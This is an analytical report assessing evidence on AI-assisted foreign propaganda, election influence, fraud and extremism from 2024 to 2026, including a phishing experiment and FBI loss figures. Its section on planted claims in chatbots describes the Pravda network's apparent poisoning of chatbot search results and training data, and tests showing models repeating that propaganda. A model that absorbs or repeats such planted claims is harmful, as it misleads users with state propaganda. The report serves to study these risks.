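The articles did not become more persuasive after the switch. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers noticeably more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. An earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans, described by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, had compared real covert propaganda with AI-written versions. Wack and colleagues took their own result as support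 for that experiment's conclusion that AI propaganda is comparably persuasive. DHS had expected AI to help adversaries produce "more credible messages", but this evidence suggests that it increased the number of messages and left their credibility about the same.

DC Weekly's influence came from the more than a dozen invented stories its operators launched there, not from the volume of articles it published. One story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real.

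All of this happened in 2023, so it shows how AI raises output but not what happened in the forecast period. Other evidence suggests that the growth continued. In August 2025, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had cut costs enough for many more firms to sell influence services. A pro-Russian group was experimenting with AI while imitating ABC and Politico.

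### How much of it people saw

In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, including the American one (Clegg, 2024, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*). Meta had removed about 20 new covert influence operations that year and found that such networks had made only "incremental" gains from AI. The Russian operation Doppelganger, which runs copies of real news sites, tried many times to reach Americans in October and November, but Meta said it stopped the vast majority of these attempts before any user saw them.

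The 1% figure has an uncertain denominator because fact-checkers examine only some of what people post and may not recognize AI text. It also covers only Meta's platforms. Clegg wrote that several operations had moved much of their activity to places with fewer safeguards, and that the Russian election videos had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

Researchers outside the companies found few examples, but they disagree about what this means. The Knight First Amendment Institute takes the small number of cases as support for the view that "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem". Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) reject that conclusion as premature in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. Their team at New York University spent months building an archive of AI in political communication and collected 71 examples. They had to search political ads by hand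 for a small "digitally created" label, because Meta and Google left it out of the data that researchers can download. Three other databases had fewer than 100 examples each, and a broader one at Purdue University had just under 500, going back to 2017.

Brennen and colleagues have the stronger argument about totals, because a search that misses most of the material can't show that it is rare. The databases are also a poor guide to text, because a deepfake of a candidate attracts journalists, while an AI-written article on an obscure website usually does not. However, if an AI fake had reached tens of millions of voters, somebody would probably have noticed it. AI content therefore probably did not dominate what Americans saw, but it is much harder to say how common it was.

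### Why nobody knows whether it changed votes

Even a complete list of AI fakes would not show how they affected the result. Researchers would also need to know who saw each one, and platforms mostly don't share that data. They would need to know how those people voted, but ballots are secret, so they would have to rely on what people are willing to tell pollsters. Finally, they would need to estimate how those people would have voted otherwise by comparing them with similar people who did not see the fake. Such people are hard to find because propaganda tends to reach partisans who already agree with it.

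The effects may also be too small for a survey to detect. Suppose a researcher could overcome all these problems and compare two matched groups of voters, each split about evenly between the candidates. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is about 3.92/d², where d is the difference in vote share. If a false video moved its viewers by one percentage point:

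3.92/0.01² = 39,200

Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would require 3.9 million people in each group, yet a shift that small could decide a very close state if enough people had seen the video. An experiment with 880 readers can detect a change in opinion just after people read an article, but it provides little evidence of how they vote weeks later. The lack of evidence that AI propaganda changed votes in 2024 is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a very large effect than a small one.

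### Planted claims in chatbots

DHS also warned about tampering with the data used to train AI models. The main suspect since then has been the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the articles, and many researchers think they are meant for chatbots, which could learn from them during training or find them when searching the web to answer a question. Developers can block the sites from a chatbot's searches, but removing something a model has already learned is much harder.

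In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) raised the alarm in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* later gave details of the test's design. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal, disputed the findings based on a separate test. *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025) summarized a larger test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), and The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* described the questions used. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported another test, by the British think tank Demos, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

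| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez) | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeated the claims 33% of the time |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | Supported a false claim in 5% of answers; cited a Pravda site in 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, 5 languages | Russian state-attributed content in 18% of answers |
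| Demos, July 2026 (Nilsson-Julien) | 5 models, 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian group, 3 languages | Could serve the propaganda in 16.6% of answers; rejected or debunked it in 52% |

The percentages measure different things. A chatbot that cites a Russian site to debunk it counts toward ISD's 18% but not toward the Harvard study's 5%. The choice of prompts matters at least as much. The Harvard study criticized NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as false. Its own test included five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites. The other 20 came from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories.

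The Harvard study's explanation is the "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. This fits the results well and suggests ordinary users will rarely meet the problem. But it is also compatible with deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles a year will often be the only source on an obscure claim, particularly one it made up.

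In Demos's tests, chatbots mostly resisted claims that its researchers called "lurid". Some of the models tested were old or small. OpenAI replied that its model in the study had since been retired and had never been the public version of ChatGPT.

None of these four tests can show whether the propaganda entered through training, which is what DHS warned about. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined that question using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of one monthly release, which has about 2 billion.

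To test whether such material gets into a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. The same method failed with a Doppelganger site that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so material in the archive does not always end up in the model. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover them. Russian state propaganda has therefore reached the training data of at least one major model, but it is still unknown whether the Pravda network has changed any model's answers this way.

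### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 fall outside the forecast period. Before the vote, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics from earlier elections. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia had been more aggressive than China or Iran.

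More recently, foreign operators had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan whole propaganda campaigns abroad, according to Drozdiak, though it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the tools could help them choose audiences and make their interference more effective. If so, AI would start to help with distribution, where it had made the least difference in 2024.

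The federal government had become less able to spot foreign influence campaigns. Axios reported that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation with state officials and industry before the midterms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* found that the administration had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the defenses could keep up with the threats.

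These cuts also affect what the public can learn. When DFRLab launched its tracker of foreign interference in October 2024, half of its attributions came from US government statements and actions. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relied on threat reports from technology companies, which see mainly their own systems, and from independent monitors. With fewer officials looking for campaigns, a drop in the number exposed would be weak evidence that there were fewer of them.

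## Fraud and violent extremism: wider use, uneven evidence of harm

The parts of the 2025 edition that MeriTalk quoted do not forecast how much money Americans would lose to AI-assisted fraud. Their only judgments relevant to fraud are that AI would improve social engineering and had already made phishing quicker and cheaper. Both could be right even if losses did not rise, for instance if banks and e-mail providers got better at stopping scams.

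### How AI changes a scam

Criminals use language models to collect information about the people they plan to scam, according to Cornerstone, a newsletter from Homeland Security Investigations (the main investigative arm of DHS). Knowing where someone works or studies makes it easier to write a message they will believe.

Bad grammar used to make phishing e-mails fairly easy to spot, but language models remove that clue. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning issued two months after the DHS forecast, said that the technology can correct criminals' mistakes and reduces the time and effort they need to deceive people.

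Some criminals also impersonate specific people. Widely available tools can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials*. In "distress" scams, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble. Other criminals make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to recommend an investment.

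Romance and investment scams also require somebody to keep the victim talking, and AI probably saves the most labor on this task. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labor. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), named after the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers using AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient.

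### An experiment with phishing e-mails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured some of these savings. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, by offering a $5 gift card. The participants expected targeted marketing e-mails and did not know they would receive phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked on the link.

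| Group | E-mail | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary spam message with little personal detail | 12% |
| Human experts | One message offering research work, written to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate message for each person, based on what the AI found online | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, with a person correcting the research or wording where necessary | 56% |

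The AI matched the experts, but the comparison is rough. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups that both clicked 54% of the time is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 25) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points in either direction. The AI could really be quite a lot better or worse than the experts. The 42-point gap between the AI e-mails and the control is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't isolate what AI contributed, because the control message was also much less relevant to its readers. The experts did just as well with one good message. A click is also not a loss. In the experiment it led to a survey, whereas a real victim would still have had to enter a password or send money.

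The evidence on time and money is more useful, and it strongly supports what DHS wrote about time and resources. The AI found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, each target took about 34 minutes, or 14 targets in an eight-hour day. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes per message. Without checking, each e-mail cost about four cents in fees, so $100 would cover 2,500 targets.

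DHS had also suggested that defenders automate more of their work. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the study's AI e-mails, identified 97% of 363 phishing e-mails as suspicious. It raised no false alarms on 18 genuine e-mails, though that is a small sample for judging a filter that might handle thousands of genuine messages a day.

### Fake messages from senior officials

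In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April impersonators had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former federal and state officials. The impersonators tried to build rapport and then get into the target's personal accounts, for example by sending a malicious link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. They could then use an official's contact list to deceive other people.

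One of the officials they imitated was Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Biometric Update reported that senators, governors and business leaders received the calls and messages, and that some heard a voice that resembled hers. The requests included money transfers and a list of people who might be eligible for presidential pardons.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, dated the activity back to 2023, so this kind of impersonation was already going on when DHS predicted better social engineering. The impersonators told some targets that they might meet the president or join a company's board. They asked for authentication codes, copies of passports and transfers to foreign banks. The FBI did not say in either warning how many people the impersonators had deceived.

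Even a good imitation of a voice can fail to deceive its target. An employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received calls, texts and a voicemail from someone impersonating the chief executive with a fake voice. The messages came over WhatsApp and demanded urgent action, which made the employee suspicious enough to ignore and report them.

In 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were posing as staff of its own complaint center and using AI-generated videos to defraud people who had already lost money to a scam.

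### What the FBI's loss figures measure

The FBI's complaint center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It received 22,364 such complaints that year (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total). It has no separate figure for 2024, so these numbers don't show whether AI-related fraud grew during the forecast period.

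| Type of scam | AI-related losses (millions) | All reported losses (millions) | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 | $8,648.6 | 7.3% |
| Business e-mail compromise | $30.3 | $3,046.6 | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $19.5 | $2,134.7 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19.0 | $929.3 | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 | $362.9 | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10.3 | $215.8 | 4.8% |
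| Government impersonation | $7.1 | $797.9 | 0.9% |

Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses. Business e-mail compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, was a distant second. Distress scams, the usual example of voice-cloning fraud, accounted for a little over $5 million.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. This misses victims who never realized that a chatbot was writing the messages. It may also include people who lost money in a fake fund that promised to trade with AI, even if the criminals used none. Such false claims do occur. Cornerstone describes settlements between the Securities and Exchange Commission and two investment advisers that had misled people about their use of AI. The $893 million figure could therefore be too high or too low.

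The FBI thought the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses showed that many victims do not realize how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

Financial losses are also a poor measure of some of the harm. In the employment cases, applicants used fake voices in online job interviews, and the FBI believes most of them wanted access to the employer's computer network.

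### Why the rise in fraud cannot be credited to AI

Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion. They had risen by 33% in 2024 and 21% in 2023, so growth did not speed up in the year DHS was forecasting. Even if all the AI-related losses had been new in 2025, which is very unlikely, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

Complaints are also an unreliable guide to how much crime there is. The FBI received about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, and 191,561 in 2025. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. AI is a poor explanation for both changes. Part of the reason is probably a change in who reports or in how the center sorts complaints.

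Estimating AI's share of scam losses would require a representative sample of scams, including unreported ones, and some idea of how much the criminals would have stolen without AI. No such sample appears to exist.

Other published figures are much larger. Interpol found AI-enhanced fraud to be 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to SOFX's *AI-Enabled Fraud Now Funding Terror Groups, INTERPOL Reports* (2026). Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers have a large audience. Cornerstone repeats a prediction by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. The last two figures are projections. The Interpol figure compares criminals who use AI with those who don't, and the better-organized gangs may have adopted it first.

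### Extremist propaganda and recruitment

The terrorism section of the 2024 edition had not mentioned AI. Extremists were using it well before DHS added them to its AI forecast in October 2024, so the forecast about their messaging again predicted that an existing practice would continue. *Confronting Terrorist Innovation*, in Police Chief Magazine, reports that in 2023 the Islamic State published a guide for its members on using generative AI securely, and also describes propaganda with AI-generated news anchors. In May 2024 the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT), a partnership of DHS, the FBI, the National Counterterrorism Center and state and local agencies, issued a notice on the subject, *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

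AI saves extremists much the same work as it saves a foreign propaganda service, but both still have to find an audience. Recruitment is harder, because a recruiter has to find someone receptive, win their trust and persuade them to do something dangerous. A chatbot could handle some of those conversations, as it does for romance scammers, but public evidence that AI has brought people into extremist groups is hard to find.

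Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism, doubt that new technology transforms it as readily as analysts tend to assume. They accept that extremists built whole recruitment operations on social media before the platforms had moderation teams, but they object to the assumption that any new destructive tactic must be a turning point or lead to mass radicalization. Still, the social media example suggests that a technology can matter a great deal to recruitment if extremists have several years to learn to use it and companies respond slowly.

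### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States, MPR News (2025) reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activity, according to TechYes.

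McMahill's comment shows that this use of ChatGPT was new to the police, but it is little help in judging whether Livelsberger could have managed without it. The department published a 78-page report in November 2025, and *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (Bussey, 2025) found few new details in it. According to The Black Vault's summary, *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*, police recovered Livelsberger's chat history and concluded that he acted alone, but their investigation ended when the Defense Department classified his manifesto. The summary includes no conclusion about what ChatGPT added.

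It is also debatable whether this case belongs under a forecast about violent extremists. Livelsberger's notes contained political complaints but also grief over fellow soldiers who had died, and the police avoided calling the attack terrorism before verifying the evidence.

The Palm Springs case fits the forecast better, since federal officials called it domestic terrorism. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus carried out a suicide car bombing at a fertility clinic. He had consulted an AI chat application months earlier, according to a federal complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The complaint was against another man, whom the Justice Department accused of sending Bartkus large quantities of materials for the bomb. Neither OPB nor the Justice Department reported a finding that the chatbot affected the attack. If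 the allegations are true, Bartkus also had human help, which makes it harder to attribute the attack to AI.

Both attacks fell within the forecast period, and they show that some attackers consulted chatbots. To show that the chatbots affected the attacks, investigators would need evidence that a chatbot gave the attacker information he could not easily have found elsewhere, or that its help made the attack happen sooner or do more harm.

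The deadliest attack of that New Year's Day took place in New Orleans a few hours before the Las Vegas explosion. An Islamic State supporter killed 14 people by driving a pickup truck into a crowd, a method that doesn't require a chatbot's advice. The security company Recorded Future expected in *US Violent Extremists Likely Shifting Focus to Targeted Physical Threats in 2025* that Islamic State supporters would keep choosing simple weapons such as guns, knives and vehicles. It thought violent extremists were "very likely" to adopt generative AI and other new technologies faster, but unlikely to change their tactics much in the short term. This forecast is more informative than the DHS one because it separates how often extremists use AI from how much AI changes what they do.

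The Justice Department arrested six Islamic State sympathizers on federal charges in 2023 and nine in 2024, according to George Washington University figures cited by Recorded Future. With so few cases, a change of that size can easily be due to chance, and a modest effect of AI on the number of plots would be hard to detect.

### Terrorist fraud and the warnings of 2026

Several warnings in 2026 also linked AI to terrorist fundraising. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, argued that language models could help terrorists write personalized appeals to donors, commit fraud and hide the proceeds. JCAT's *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability* (2026), published in June, was for police and companies that "may encounter" generative AI in fraud that supports terrorism. Both describe a plausible risk without establishing how much money is involved.

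The headline of SOFX's article on Interpol goes further, claiming that AI-enabled fraud is already funding terrorist groups. But the article reports that groups in parts of Africa have turned to online fraud and cryptocurrency scams, which criminals were running long before generative AI.

In September 2026 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, released a 103-page report on how threats had changed in the 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee wrote that AI has "made it easier for unsophisticated threat actors to conduct complex attacks" (quoted in Billy House, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, Newsday, 2026). There is good evidence of this for hacking, since by 2026 people with modest resources were using AI agents to break into company networks. The evidence is much weaker for physical attacks.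 Livelsberger was a trained special forces soldier, Bartkus allegedly had a supplier, and investigators have not shown in either case that a chatbot made the attack possible.
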